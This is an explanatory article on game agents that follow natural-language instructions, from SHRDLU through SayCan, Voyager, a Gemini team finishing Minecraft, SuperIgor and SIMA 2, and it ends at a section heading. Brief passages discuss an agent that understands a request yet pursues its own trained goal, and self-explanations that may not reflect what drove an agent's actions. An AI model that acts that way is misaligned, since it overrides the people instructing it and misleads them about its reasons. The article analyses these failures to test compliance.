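# Instructing game agents in natural language: compliance, persuasion and grounding

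## Instructions, agents and simulated worlds

An instruction-following agent is a computer program that acts in a video game or another simulated world and takes typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. It has to turn each request into movements, key presses or other operations that carry it out. Researchers have built such programs since the late 1960s. The early ones ran on handwritten rules, while recent ones, such as Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, run on neural networks trained on text, images and recorded play. Games suit this research because an experimenter can restart the same scene as often as needed and check in the game's own records what the agent did.

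In a survival game, a character might have to find food, keep warm and avoid wolves. A player types "put out the campfire". The fire burns a few metres from the character, an empty bucket lies on the ground, and a stream runs behind the trees.

### Observations, actions and policies

The agent is the program that controls the character. At each step it receives an observation, written o, which may be the picture on the screen or a list such as "campfire, lit, four metres ahead; bucket, empty". The agent then chooses an action, written a, such as pressing the key to walk forward or, in a game with coarser controls, issuing a single command to pick up the bucket. The game computes the result and supplies the next observation. Putting out the fire takes many steps, and most of them, such as walking to the stream or turning round, have no visible connection with fire.

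A policy, π(a | o), is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action a for a given observation o. When the character faces the fire with a full bucket, a policy might give 0.8 to tipping the bucket, 0.15 to stepping closer and 0.05 to all other actions combined. The player can't change these probabilities by typing an instruction, because the policy doesn't take text as input. A language-conditioned policy, π(a | o, ℓ), also takes the instruction ℓ as input, so the same observation can lead to different behaviour. Tipping the bucket might still get 0.8 if the instruction is "put out the campfire", but it should get almost nothing if the instruction is "cook the fish".

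The instruction stays fixed while the observation changes, and the agent draws a new action at every step, so errors add up. If a policy picks a suitable key 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through 300 steps without an error only about 5 per cent of the time. A useful agent therefore has to recover from mistakes as well as avoid them.

The notation also gives a precise meaning to compliance, which is doing what an instruction asks because someone gave it. If the character would have emptied the bucket over the fire whatever the player typed, it has not complied, even though the fire is out. Compliance requires that some other instruction in the same scene would have produced different behaviour.

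Designers can obtain such a policy in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record people playing and the instruction each person was following, then train the network to raise the probability of the key the person pressed, by maximising the sum of log π(a | o, ℓ) over all recorded steps. The method needs no definition of success, but the network learns whatever regularities the recordings contain. If every recorded player who held a full bucket near a fire went on to put the fire out, the network can predict the next key from the picture alone, so training does not push it to use the words.

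Reinforcement learning replaces the recordings with trial and error. The designer writes a reward, for instance 1 when the game lists the campfire as out and 0 otherwise, and training changes the policy to increase the expected total of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. An agent that starts from random key presses will almost never fetch water and pour it on a fire by chance, so designers often begin with imitation and add reinforcement afterwards. They also need to define the reward carefully, because this one would give the agent a 1 even if rain put out the fire.

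A pretrained language model is a network trained on a large amount of text, often with images, before it is used in a game. Its basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text. To predict well after "they put out the campfire with a bucket of", the network must give a high probability to "water", and through such predictions it learns that "put out", "extinguish" and "douse" can name the same act. The text does not show which key tips the bucket in a particular game or where the stream is in the current picture, so the model's knowledge of words still has to be connected to the controls.

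### SHRDLU

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1968 and 1970, was the first well-known program to link English instructions to a simulated world. It did not use learning. A user typed sentences at a terminal, and a screen showed a simulated hand moving blocks and pyramids on a table that also held a box. In his doctoral thesis on the system, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) reported a vocabulary of 200 words and a wait of 5 to 20 seconds for each reply.

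Winograd gave SHRDLU its scene as a list of facts, such as that B1 is a block, that B1 is red and that B1 supports B2, along with sizes and coordinates. He assumed that the robot had some kind of eye to supply these facts, so the program did no visual processing itself. It handled every sentence by consulting or changing the list.

The first stage was parsing, the analysis of a sentence into grammatical parts. The parser marked each part with features, such as whether a clause was an imperative or a question, and checked meaning as it went. Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, illustrated this with "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". The sentence has two readings because "on the block" can identify the pyramid or give its destination. The parser first took "the blue pyramid on the block" as a description of one object. When a second routine searched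 the list of facts and found no such pyramid, the parser went back and took the other reading.

Next, the program turned the parsed sentence into a procedure. The phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" became five goals in PLANNER, a programming language that Carl Hewitt had designed for deduction: find an X that is a block, check that it is red, check that its sides are equal, find a Y that is a pyramid, and check that X supports Y. If a check failed, PLANNER returned to the last choice and tried another object. The dictionary also consisted of small programs. The entry for "pick up" tested whether its object was singular or plural, because picking up one block meant grasping and lifting it, whereas "pick up all of your toys" meant packing them into the box.

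Carrying out the procedure was a matter of breaking goals into smaller goals. Winograd's thesis traces what happened when the hand held block B2 and the goal was to grasp B1:

1. The program checked that B1 was an object the hand could move and that the hand was not already holding it.
2. Because the hand held B2, the program set the goal of getting rid of B2. That goal called a routine for putting things on the table, which searched for a large enough gap and worked out the coordinates.
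3. It then set the goal of clearing the top of B1. Anything standing there had to be grasped and moved in its turn, so the grasping routine called itself.
4. Finally it planned a move of the hand to the top of B1 and recorded B1 as grasped.

The program built all of this from three basic actions: moving the hand, grasping and letting go. It completed the plan before moving anything on the screen. If a block set down in step 2 would obstruct a later step, the planner went back and chose another place for it.

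SHRDLU also kept a partial record of which goal had given rise to which, so it could answer questions about its own behaviour, and an observer could trace an action back to an instruction. In the published dialogue, the user asks why the hand had picked up a green pyramid, then asks the reason for each answer. The chain ends with "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO". The program printed this when it reached a goal that came directly from a sentence, which Winograd had given a special marker in place of a reason.

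### Why it worked, and where it stopped

Winograd chose the small world on purpose, arguing in the lectures that success with language depends on deep knowledge of the subject, and that a program for translating a newspaper would need all the varied knowledge a human reader uses. One person could write down the knowledge needed for a table of blocks.

SHRDLU's list of facts was also complete, with the position of every object and a record of every move. When the user claimed that five blocks had been to the left of the box at an earlier moment, SHRDLU used these facts to reply that there had been only four, and named them. An agent that sees only the screen of a survival game cannot reason this way, since a bucket it cannot see may be behind a tree. The simulated hand also made the task easier, because it picked up a block by moving over the centre of its top surface and switching on a "magnet",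 so a grasp that the plan allowed did not slip.

If the user had typed "put out the campfire", SHRDLU would have stopped at the unknown word, as it did at "steeple" in the dialogue. The user could then define "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU could build one, because the definition used only concepts it already had. A campfire can't be defined as an arrangement of blocks, so a programmer would have had to add burning, water, containers that fill and empty, and a procedure for extinguishing fires. The programmer would then have had to work out how each of these affected the existing routines, including whether the hand may grasp a burning block, whether a box holds water, and what happens to a wooden tower beside a fire. Each addition raises more such questions, and a game with thousands of objects raises far more than anyone can answer by hand. *The problem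 with SHRDLU*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, notes that the program also mingled its language processing with its planning, and that later researchers found it hard to extract lessons for other systems.

Winograd acknowledged that SHRDLU's language handling was also limited, since it made almost no use of the speaker's goals. He gives the example "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke". If this follows "Where is the tool box?", the listener takes "it" to mean the table, because people don't use tools to mend a Coke bottle. If it follows "Where is the furniture polish?", the listener takes "it" to mean the bottle, because people don't polish a broken table. Rules about grammar and recent mentions do not settle such cases. The lectures also describe the "brittleness" of language programs of the time, which failed completely on input slightly different from what they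 were built to handle.

The published dialogue overstates how well SHRDLU handled free typing. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd recalled working through the dialogue line by line. He said the program would probably have answered a question close to one in the dialogue, but nobody tried to make it usable by strangers. The dialogue is good evidence that the method can turn a typed sentence into a finished action, but it gives little indication of how often the program would have done so for other people.

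### Four ways for an instruction to fail

When SHRDLU did not carry out a command, it usually printed a message that helped the user locate the fault. It answered "stack up two pyramids" with "I CAN'T" after trying and failing. When told to "grasp the pyramid" with three pyramids in view, it replied that it did not understand which one the user meant. It also told the user when it did not know a word. A learned policy outputs probabilities for keys and no such message, so the player sees only what the character does.

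Suppose a player types "put out the campfire" and, a minute later, the character is chopping wood while the fire still burns. At least four different faults could cause this.

- **The agent cannot do the task.** It never learned to fill a bucket, and it drifts into something that it did learn to do in forests.
- **It misreads the words.** It treats "put out" as in "put out the chairs", and is collecting wood in order to set up a second campfire.
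- **It does not use the words.** Most players in its training recordings chopped wood at this point, and it would do the same under any instruction.
- **It understands the words and does something else.** The night is cold, its training rewarded survival, and it is gathering fuel to keep the fire alight.

Winograd proposed an everyday test of understanding in the lectures: if someone asks for something and the listener does it or tries to do it, the listener understood the request. Chopping wood fails that test in all four cases, although in the last of them the agent understood perfectly well. Winograd also warned against the opposite error. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist of the 1960s, answered any sentence containing "mother" with a request to hear more about the user's family, and people credited it with understanding that it did not have. An agent that announces "I'm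 keeping the fire going because it's cold" may likewise be producing a plausible sentence that has no connection with whatever chose its actions. (Whether a program's words mean anything at all is an older dispute among philosophers.)

Behaviour under controlled changes is better evidence. The experimenter returns to the same saved moment and changes one thing each time. The instruction might become "catch a fish", or the same request might be reworded as "extinguish the campfire". The character might start beside the fire with a full bucket in hand, or the cold night might become a warm, safe afternoon. Comparing the agent's behaviour across these versions makes it possible to tell the faults apart.

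| Fault | "Catch a fish" | "Extinguish the campfire" | Full bucket in hand | Warm afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot do the task | Behaviour changes | Fire burns on | Fire goes out, if fetching water was the obstacle | Fire burns on |
| Misreads the words | Behaviour changes | Fire goes out | Fire burns on | Fire burns on |
| Does not use the words | Behaviour stays the same | Behaviour stays the same | Any change also appears under other instructions | Any change also appears under other instructions |
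| Understands, does something else | Behaviour changes | Fire burns on | Fire burns on | Fire goes out |

Real cases are less clear-cut than those in the table. A policy is probabilistic, so the experimenter has to compare how often the fire goes out over many runs in each condition. Faults can also occur together. If an agent misreads "put out" and also cannot fill a bucket, rewording the request will appear to change nothing. Supplying a full bucket does not help either if the agent cannot tip it, so the experimenter has to find out whether the character ever empties a bucket under any instruction.

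The first change, giving a different instruction in the same scene, is called a counterfactual test, and it is worth running after successes as well as failures. An agent that has learned to douse every fire it meets will pass every trial of "put out the campfire", and the fault will show only when a player asks it to keep the fire burning.

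## Language models that select skills or write programs

A pretrained language model supplies much of the everyday knowledge that Winograd had to write into SHRDLU by hand, but designers still have to connect the model to the game's controls. Some train the model itself to output key presses. Others have the model produce only text, which a separate component, such as a trained policy or a software library, turns into game actions. That component can act only on the kinds of text its designers prepared it for.

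### Planning without further training

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) tested whether models such as GPT-3 could plan household tasks without being trained for the job ("zero-shot"). The plans had to run in VirtualHome, a simulated house whose character accepts steps such as "walk to living room" or "open fridge". Its 42 basic actions combine with the objects in the house to give 47,522 allowed steps. The researchers showed the model one task with its plan, added the name of a new task, such as "make breakfast", and let the model continue the text.

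Ten people then judged whether the steps in each plan would complete the task. They accepted 78 per cent of the plans from the largest GPT-3 model, compared with 70 per cent of plans that other people had written using only the allowed steps. But VirtualHome could run only 8 per cent of the GPT-3 plans. "I first walk to the bedroom" did not fit the required format, and "microwave the chocolate milk" named an action and an object that VirtualHome did not recognise. A plan also failed if it took milk from a closed fridge.

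To repair the plans, Huang and colleagues used a second, smaller language model that turns phrases into vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions when the phrases have similar meanings. Each time the planner proposed a step, the system compared its vector with those of all 47,522 allowed steps and chose the closest match, giving some weight to the probability the planner had assigned to its own phrase. It added the matched step to the plan before asking for the next one, so the planner continued from what the character would actually do. The system also chose a more relevant example to show the planner at the start.

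With these changes, VirtualHome could run 73 per cent of the plans, but the judges accepted only 66 per cent. Translating the plans into allowed steps lost some accuracy, because a phrase such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" does not correspond to any single step. Other plans stopped early when no allowed step was similar enough.

In this design, the language model interprets the request and VirtualHome carries out the steps. The planner receives no information about the room, and its plans refer to only one object of each kind, so it cannot handle "stack two plates on the right side of a cup". In the survival game, the planner might write "pour water on the campfire" when the bucket is empty.

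### SayCan: weighing usefulness against feasibility

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, added information about the current scene. Their system, SayCan, controlled a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen, but the same calculation works for a game character. The robot had a set of skills, each of which performed a short task with a description such as "pick up the sponge". At every decision SayCan computed two numbers for each skill k:

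- **p(k | ℓ)** is the probability that the language model gives to the skill's description as the next step in a plan for instruction ℓ.
- **p(success | o, k)** is an estimate of the chance that the skill will succeed, given the current observation o. It comes from a value function, a network that learns by reinforcement learning to predict future reward. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the expected reward is the probability of success (leaving aside any discount for delay).

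SayCan runs the skill with the largest product:

k* = argmax p(k | ℓ) × p(success | o, k)

Here "argmax" means the k for which the product is largest. Ahn and colleagues read the product as the chance that the skill makes progress on the instruction. This reading assumes that a skill makes progress with probability p(k | ℓ) if it succeeds and makes none if it fails.

Suppose the player types "put out the campfire" while an empty bucket lies on the ground. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

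| Skill | Serves the instruction | Can succeed now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour water | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Pick up bucket | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Chop tree | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The language model alone would choose to pour water, but there is no water to pour, so SayCan adds "pick up bucket" to the plan instead. It then computes both numbers again from the new situation. Once the character has filled the bucket, the estimate for pouring might rise to 0.9, and SayCan would choose to pour. It keeps adding steps until "done" gets the highest score.

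A weakness of the formula is that it only compares the available skills and sets no minimum score below which the agent should stop and ask for help. If there were no bucket nearby, the estimate for picking one up might fall to 0.01 and its product to 0.003. "Chop tree" would then have the highest product, 0.09, and the character would start cutting wood even though the language model had ranked that skill last.

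Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions in a replica of the kitchen, with three people judging each attempt. SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84 per cent of the instructions, and the robot completed 74 per cent. Without the success estimates, using only the language model's preferences, the share of suitable plans fell to 67 per cent. The difference was largest for 11 instructions given when the task was at different stages of completion, so that the right next step depended on what had already happened. SayCan planned 7 of these correctly with the estimates and 2 without them. The sample is small, but one would expect information about the scene to help most with such instructions.

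The language model was necessary too. A policy trained on the short skill descriptions completed none of the 101 tasks when the researchers gave it the full instructions directly. It had learned to respond to phrases like "pick up the sponge", but a person might say "I spilled my drink, can you help?".

SayCan had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", but having the model write a short explanation before choosing a skill helped. It also tended to finish too early, such as after bringing one of two objects. Still, Ahn and colleagues considered the range and quality of its skills the main bottleneck. After they added skills for using a drawer, SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them. SayCan handles requests outside its list of skills worse, since it can only substitute a skill that it has. If a player asked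 for water to be poured slowly to avoid scattering the embers, the nearest option would still be "pour water".

### Voyager: writing new skills as programs

A program can repeat an action, test a condition and call other programs, so a model that writes code can create skills that nobody listed in advance. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks, make tools and fight monsters. GPT-4 wrote JavaScript programs that called Mineflayer, an open-source library of commands for operating a Minecraft character.

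Voyager worked in a loop:

1. GPT-4 received a text description of the character's belongings, health and surroundings, and proposed a task of suitable difficulty.
2. It wrote a program for the task, and the system ran the program in the game.
3. The system returned messages from the game, for example that the character needed seven more iron ingots, along with any programming errors. GPT-4 used these to revise the program.
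4. A second instance of GPT-4 checked the character's state and judged whether the task was complete. If not, it suggested a correction. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moved on to another task.

In one case GPT-4 wrote a program to make an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft. The error message led it to make a wooden axe from acacia planks instead. The system stored each successful program in a skill library, along with a vector for its description. For each new task, it retrieved the five programs with the closest descriptions for GPT-4 to build on.

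Over 160 rounds, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It made iron tools in all three of its runs and diamond tools in one. A version without the skill library never made diamond tools. Wang and colleagues then placed Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. It completed each task in all three attempts, averaging about 20 rounds, compared with about 30 for the version without the library.

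Voyager set most of its own tasks, so these results are better evidence of its ability to write programs than of its ability to follow a person's instructions. When it was given a task, GPT-4 interpreted the words and the program acted through Mineflayer. Voyager could not have followed an instruction that depended on appearance, such as "make the roof look like the one next door", because its observations were text, not images.

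### Four Gemini agents finish Minecraft

Three years later, a team at Google DeepMind gave agents of this type a much longer task. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, after 27.23 hours. Each was a copy of the same general-purpose coding agent, ran on the Gemini 4 Argon model and controlled one character through Mineflayer.

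The game instructions were one paragraph and a brief note that the agents were a team of four. The paragraph set the goal of defeating the dragon from the world's ordinary starting point, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and left the agents to divide the work. They also received directions for running code, using the chat and finding Mineflayer's documentation. General instructions, the same for every environment, told them to check their results, build reusable tools, record lessons in a shared memory and report honestly. Nobody gave them a strategy, a route or a library of skills. They had web search, but their programs and chat messages show no sign that they used it for the game.

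Faldor and colleagues point out that Gemini 4 Argon had already learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data. This knowledge let the agents expand a short instruction into a long chain of tasks. They had to make iron tools, open a portal to a second region called the Nether and collect two rare ingredients there. They used these to make the twelve "eyes" that open a hidden underground portal to the End, where the dragon lives.

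The agents received all information about the game as text. After running a program, an agent could read its character's position, health and inventory, the program's findings, any errors and recent chat messages. Mineflayer also gave the exact type and position of nearby blocks and creatures, even behind solid rock, and exposed the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase. A human player has to judge some of this by eye and cannot see other parts at all.

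The Mineflayer library also handled the characters' movements, while the agents decided what to do and in what order. An agent could order its character to walk to a point, dig or place a block, make an item or attack, and a Mineflayer add-on planned routes around obstacles. A short program could therefore send a character to a location and have it mine all the iron ore nearby.

Ten minutes into the run, one agent proposed a division of labour in the chat, and within two hours the team had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the Nether. To find the second portal, an agent called janesick used eyes of ender, which fly towards the underground structure that contains it when thrown. The agent threw two from different places, recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two lines crossed. The calculated point was 43 metres from the portal room, which was well over a kilometre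 from the team's base.

The fight in the End took nearly 14 hours. Ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. Experienced players know to destroy the crystals first, but the agents spent more than seven hours in the End before they began to do so. One agent eventually worked out that a character could stack dirt to climb beside each pillar and then punch the crystal. The team destroyed all ten over the next 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

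By that point the agents had written 2,783 programs, 22 per cent of which ended in an error, and their characters had died 605 times. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) attributes 351 of these deaths to ordinary monsters, 69 to the dragon, 67 to drowning, 57 to falls into the void and 47 to lava. Some of the falls were deliberate, because a character that dies returns to its bed, so jumping was a quick way out of the End. The model usage up to the win would have cost about $520 at the introductory list price. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* gives a figure of $810, which covers the whole session, including a fifth agent that monitored the others and a day of play after the win.

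The agents also built up a collection of reusable code, as Voyager had, but no designer had set up a skill library for them. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent posted a warning about a fault in Mineflayer's crafting command, along with a way to avoid it. A function containing the fix later appeared in 655 programs by all four agents. Writing programs in advance also caused problems. One program posted a false success message in the chat because it could send the message without checking the result. The agent that wrote the program posted a correction two minutes later.

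The server log confirms the win, and none of the programs used a server command. But the team describes only one run, on the Easy setting, so it is unclear how often the method would succeed. Two hobby projects had reported killing the dragon with AI agents shortly before, so the team's claim to the first autonomous completion depends on having used only the standard Mineflayer library. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, one of these projects gave a single Claude Opus 5 agent 37 ready-made tools, and the agent won in under four hours with one death, on the harder Normal setting. One run of each system, with different models, is not enough to establish why the single agent was faster, but well-designed tools may have spared it much of the trial and error.

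The run is also weak evidence of compliance, because defeating the dragon is the usual way to finish Minecraft and the team did not report a test with a different objective.

A person also could not have steered these agents from moment to moment, because chat messages reached an agent only in the output of its next program, and half of the programs ran for more than 33.5 seconds. If a player had typed "stop, you're about to hit me", the character would have carried on unless its current program checked the chat. Faldor and colleagues add that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

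### Planners that hand goals to a trained policy

Minecraft had a library with functions for walking and digging. In a game without one, designers can train a policy to perform such actions and use a language model to set its goals. This is a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | o, g), which takes a goal g as input instead of the player's sentence.

*Instruction Following with Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in Virtual Environments* (Volovikova, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2024) introduces IGOR, a system that illustrates the basic arrangement. Given "Vanquish a pair of undead and gather water", its language model outputs three subtasks: defeat a zombie, defeat a zombie, collect water. A second component converts each subtask into a numerical code and passes the codes to the policy one at a time, moving on when the game shows that the current subtask is complete. During training, it also gives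 the policy a reward of 1 for each completed subtask. The policy never receives the player's words, so whether the player wrote "vanquish" or "kill" makes no difference to it. But IGOR cannot carry out a request that has no code. If its designers had not included putting out fires, the language model could interpret "put out the campfire" correctly but would have no subtask to pass on.

A successor from April 2026, SuperIgor, does without the fixed list of subtasks. Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, train the planner and the policy in alternation:

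1. A language model extracts possible subtasks from the training instructions and guesses which ones must come before others. The researchers put each question to the model many times. If it names "collect stone" as necessary for "craft a furnace" in k out of N answers, the estimated probability of that link is k/N, and the system keeps only links with strong enough support. It then arranges the subtasks into several alternative plans for each instruction.
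2. The policy learns by reinforcement learning to carry out the plans. It receives the game's picture and a vector for the current step, and it has an extra action, DONE, that brings up the next step. The reward comes only when it has completed the whole plan, so the policy has to discover for itself what each step means and when it is finished.
3. Because such a rare reward makes learning difficult, training starts with plans that contain a single step. Once the policy succeeds at a step often enough (about 70 per cent of the time), the system counts it as mastered. It then adds longer plans that contain at most one unmastered step.
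4. The researchers run the plans repeatedly and train the language model to prefer the plans that worked more often. Then the cycle begins again.

The tests of SuperIgor used CrafText, a two-dimensional game that resembles a simplified Minecraft. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did everything the instruction asked and triggered none of the game's other achievements. After two cycles, the success rate was about 0.43 for instructions with one goal and 0.21 for those that combined several. Policies that received the instructions without SuperIgor's plans reached at most 0.19 and 0.08, respectively. Rewording the combined instructions barely changed SuperIgor's success rate, which was 0.20, but new combinations of familiar goals lowered it to between 0.12 and 0.17.

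The researchers also tested four language models on their own. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the four on both kinds of instruction, scored 0.24 on single goals and 0.05 on combinations. In the same comparison, SuperIgor scored 0.56 and 0.23 after one cycle, but the main results list only 0.34 and 0.06 for that stage, so the size of its lead is uncertain. The four models are also older than the one in the Minecraft run, and their scores varied with the wording of the prompt and how the researchers described the game.

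With this design, an instruction fails if its plan contains a step that the policy has not mastered, even if the plan fits the request. After 10 billion steps of training, the policy had mastered 12 subtasks with plans from the language model and 14 with plans written by people. Volovikova and colleagues find it hard to tell whether the plans or the policy are the cause when learning stalls. The plan can also leave out part of the instruction, and the policy receives only the plan. If a player types "put out the campfire, but save the drinking water" and the planner writes only "fill bucket" and "pour water", the character may well put the fire out with the drinking water.

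## Language models trained to press the keys

Some designers give the player's whole sentence to the network that works the controls, rather than passing a plan to a separate policy. That network has to interpret people's phrasing as well as move a character, and gameplay alone provides little training in language. A pretrained language model inside the agent can provide the ability to interpret requests.

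### BERT inside an agent

An agent that learns by trial and error needs far more attempts than people could write instructions for, so researchers often had the simulator generate instructions from templates, such as "Put a mug on the tray". Agents trained this way were bad at following instructions that people phrased in their own words.

*Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (Hill, Mokrá and colleagues, 2020) tested a remedy in a simulated 3D room. It used BERT, a language model that turns each word into a vector of 768 numbers that depend on the surrounding words. The agent combined these vectors with a small picture of the room and chose among 26 movements. Reinforcement learning adjusted the rest of the network but left BERT unchanged, because learning to move takes so many updates that BERT would otherwise have adapted to the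 templates and become much less useful for other wording.

In the harder of two tasks, the room held a bed, a tray and three movable objects, and the agent had to put the right object in the right place. An agent that ignored the words would succeed about one time in six. The training instructions contained only 19 different words. The test requests, which people typed freely, contained 180, with misspellings such as "Keep the cup in atub".

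The best agent succeeded 98 per cent of the time with template instructions and 70 per cent with people's own requests. Five people who played in the agent's place succeeded only about 69 per cent of the time, because some requests were ambiguous or named the wrong object. An agent that had learned language only from the templates reached 36 per cent.

BERT accounts for only part of this difference. The simplest BERT agent scored 49 per cent on the typed requests, while an agent without BERT that had trained on templates with random typing errors scored 56 per cent. The best agent combined BERT, training with typing errors and an extra trainable layer that related words to parts of the picture. BERT's contribution is clearer when both nouns change and there are no misspellings, as in "Put a locomotive on the bunk" instead of "Put a train on the bed". On these requests the best agent scored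 70 per cent, while agents without any pretrained weights did no better than chance. Training had taught the network what to do with the vector for "train", and BERT gave "locomotive" a similar vector. But every request called for the same kind of action, so the experiment provides little evidence about instructions to do something new.

### An instructor and an executor

A year earlier, Hu, Gong and colleagues had collected a large set of examples of people obeying instructions for *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (2019). They built a strategy game in which pairs of players fought a computer opponent. One player, the instructor, typed orders but could not move anything. The other, the executor, controlled the army, and their job was to complete the current order, not to win. The instructor could send a warning if the executor strayed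 from the orders.

The 5,392 games produced 76,045 instructions, each followed by about seven actions. Many of the instructions were simple, but others were more complex, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south". Hu and colleagues trained one network to imitate the instructors and another to imitate the executors. Neither contained a pretrained language model, so both learned their words from the game data.

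Together the two networks won 57.9 per cent of games and lost 30.5 per cent against a network that imitated the executors' actions without any instructions. The pair won 49.6 per cent when the executor treated each instruction as a single symbol, and 54.2 per cent when it read the individual words but not their order. It makes sense that word order helped, since it distinguishes "attack the dragon with the archer" from "attack the archer with the dragon".

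An agent that wins games may still not follow instructions. The executor network sometimes acted without any, which Hu and colleagues attribute partly to human executors who had done the same and partly to the network not learning how its actions should depend on the instructions.

### SIMA 2: pictures in, text out

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) combined a pretrained model with human gameplay on a much larger scale. The team's first agent, SIMA 1 (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), followed brief commands such as "Go to the campfire" in a range of 3D games and could not write text itself. It had pretrained vision components but learned language from scratch, so its vocabulary was limited to the words people had used to label its training recordings.

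SIMA 2, described in December 2025, starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's Gemini model. It is a vision-language-action model, which is a model pretrained on images and text and then trained further to output actions. It receives video frames from the game, the player's instruction, and a short history that includes its own earlier text. It gets no coordinates or lists of objects, unlike the Gemini agents that finished Minecraft through the Mineflayer library.

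SIMA 2 outputs text in a fixed format, and a conventional program converts this text into mouse movements, clicks and presses of any of 96 keys. The output can also contain a reply to the player or reasoning that the player doesn't see. The model selects which of these to produce at each step.

This arrangement lets the developers keep the model's basic task of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the text for action a consists of tokens t₁ to tₙ, its probability is

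π(a | o, ℓ) = p(t₁ | o, ℓ) × p(t₂ | o, ℓ, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | o, ℓ, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Imitation learning raises the probability that the model assigns to the keys a person pressed. If the model writes reasoning first, that text becomes another input when it predicts the keys, so it can affect the action. In one demonstration, a user told SIMA 2 to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato". The model wrote that this meant the red house down the street, then walked there.

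### Why the instruction should come first

Recordings of people playing make up most of SIMA 2's training data. They come from three research environments and seven commercial games, including Valheim and No Man's Sky. The team obtained the accompanying language in two main ways:

- **Labels written afterwards.** One person plays freely, then describes what they did in each part of the recording.
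- **Setter–Solver play.** One person, the Setter, watches the game and gives instructions. Another, the Solver, has the controls and carries them out.

Both methods produce a sentence paired with frames and key presses, but the sentence caused the key presses only in Setter–Solver play. A later description can suggest a purpose the player never had. For example, a player might walk to the stream for a drink, notice a bucket, fill it and throw the water on the campfire. If the player labels the whole recording "put out the campfire", the network learns that stopping for a drink is part of putting out a fire.

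People playing freely also tend to do what the scene suggests, which gives the network less reason to use the words. A small example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. In 100 recordings, the character stands beside a fire with a full bucket and a raw fish, and the player either douses the fire or cooks the fish. Left to themselves, 95 players douse the fire. A network that ignores the labels does best by giving dousing a probability of 0.95, and its average loss is

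0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits per choice.

A network that reads the labels can reduce this loss to zero, so it gains at most 0.29 bits by using them. If a Setter asks for each action half the time, a network that ignores the instruction has a loss of one bit per choice, so training rewards attention to the instruction more than three times as strongly. The gain from using the instruction is the conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | o), which measures how much the instruction reveals about the action when the observation is known.

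Putting the instruction first does not guarantee such a gain. The Setter sees the same screen as the Solver and may ask for exactly what the Solver was about to do. The useful examples are requests the Solver would not have thought of and interruptions such as "leave the fire, there's a wolf behind you". Hill and colleagues avoided the problem by having the simulator choose the object and its destination at random, so the instruction could not be guessed from the scene. Hu and colleagues always put the instruction first, yet their executor still sometimes acted without one.

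Free play needs only one person at a time and captures a wider variety of natural behaviour. SIMA 2 learned from both kinds of recording, and its main results do not separate their effects. The team also collected attempts at set tasks, in which a player started from a saved state with an instruction such as "Craft a stone axe".

### Bridge data and reinforcement learning

People rarely explain their reasoning or chat with an instructor while they play, so the recordings contain few examples that combine reasoning, dialogue and action. To create more, the SIMA Team selected a relatively small number of good recordings and had Gemini Pro, a larger model, add reasoning and dialogue that fitted the scene and the player's actions. The resulting examples, called bridge data, include corrections of mistakes, series of instructions, questions about the scene, and pauses that teach the agent to stand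 still after completing a task.

The added reasoning plausibly explains the recorded actions, though the player may have chosen them for other reasons. The network can still learn to make its actions depend on the reasoning, because the reasoning comes before the actions in the training text.

After this supervised training, the team used reinforcement learning on tasks that each consisted of a saved game state, an instruction, and a program that checked for success. The team collected tasks by putting people into random game states and asking each person to suggest several things an agent could do from there. It added others by searching recorded play for moments when someone had reached a goal, then removed tasks that people could not finish within a time limit. SIMA 2 received a reward when it completed a task or correctly answered a question about the scene. Some tasks gave additional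 rewards meant to make the agent easier to control.

Training with several tasks for the same state works as a kind of counterfactual test, because an agent that ignores the instructions cannot reliably earn the rewards for opposite requests.

### How well SIMA 2 performed

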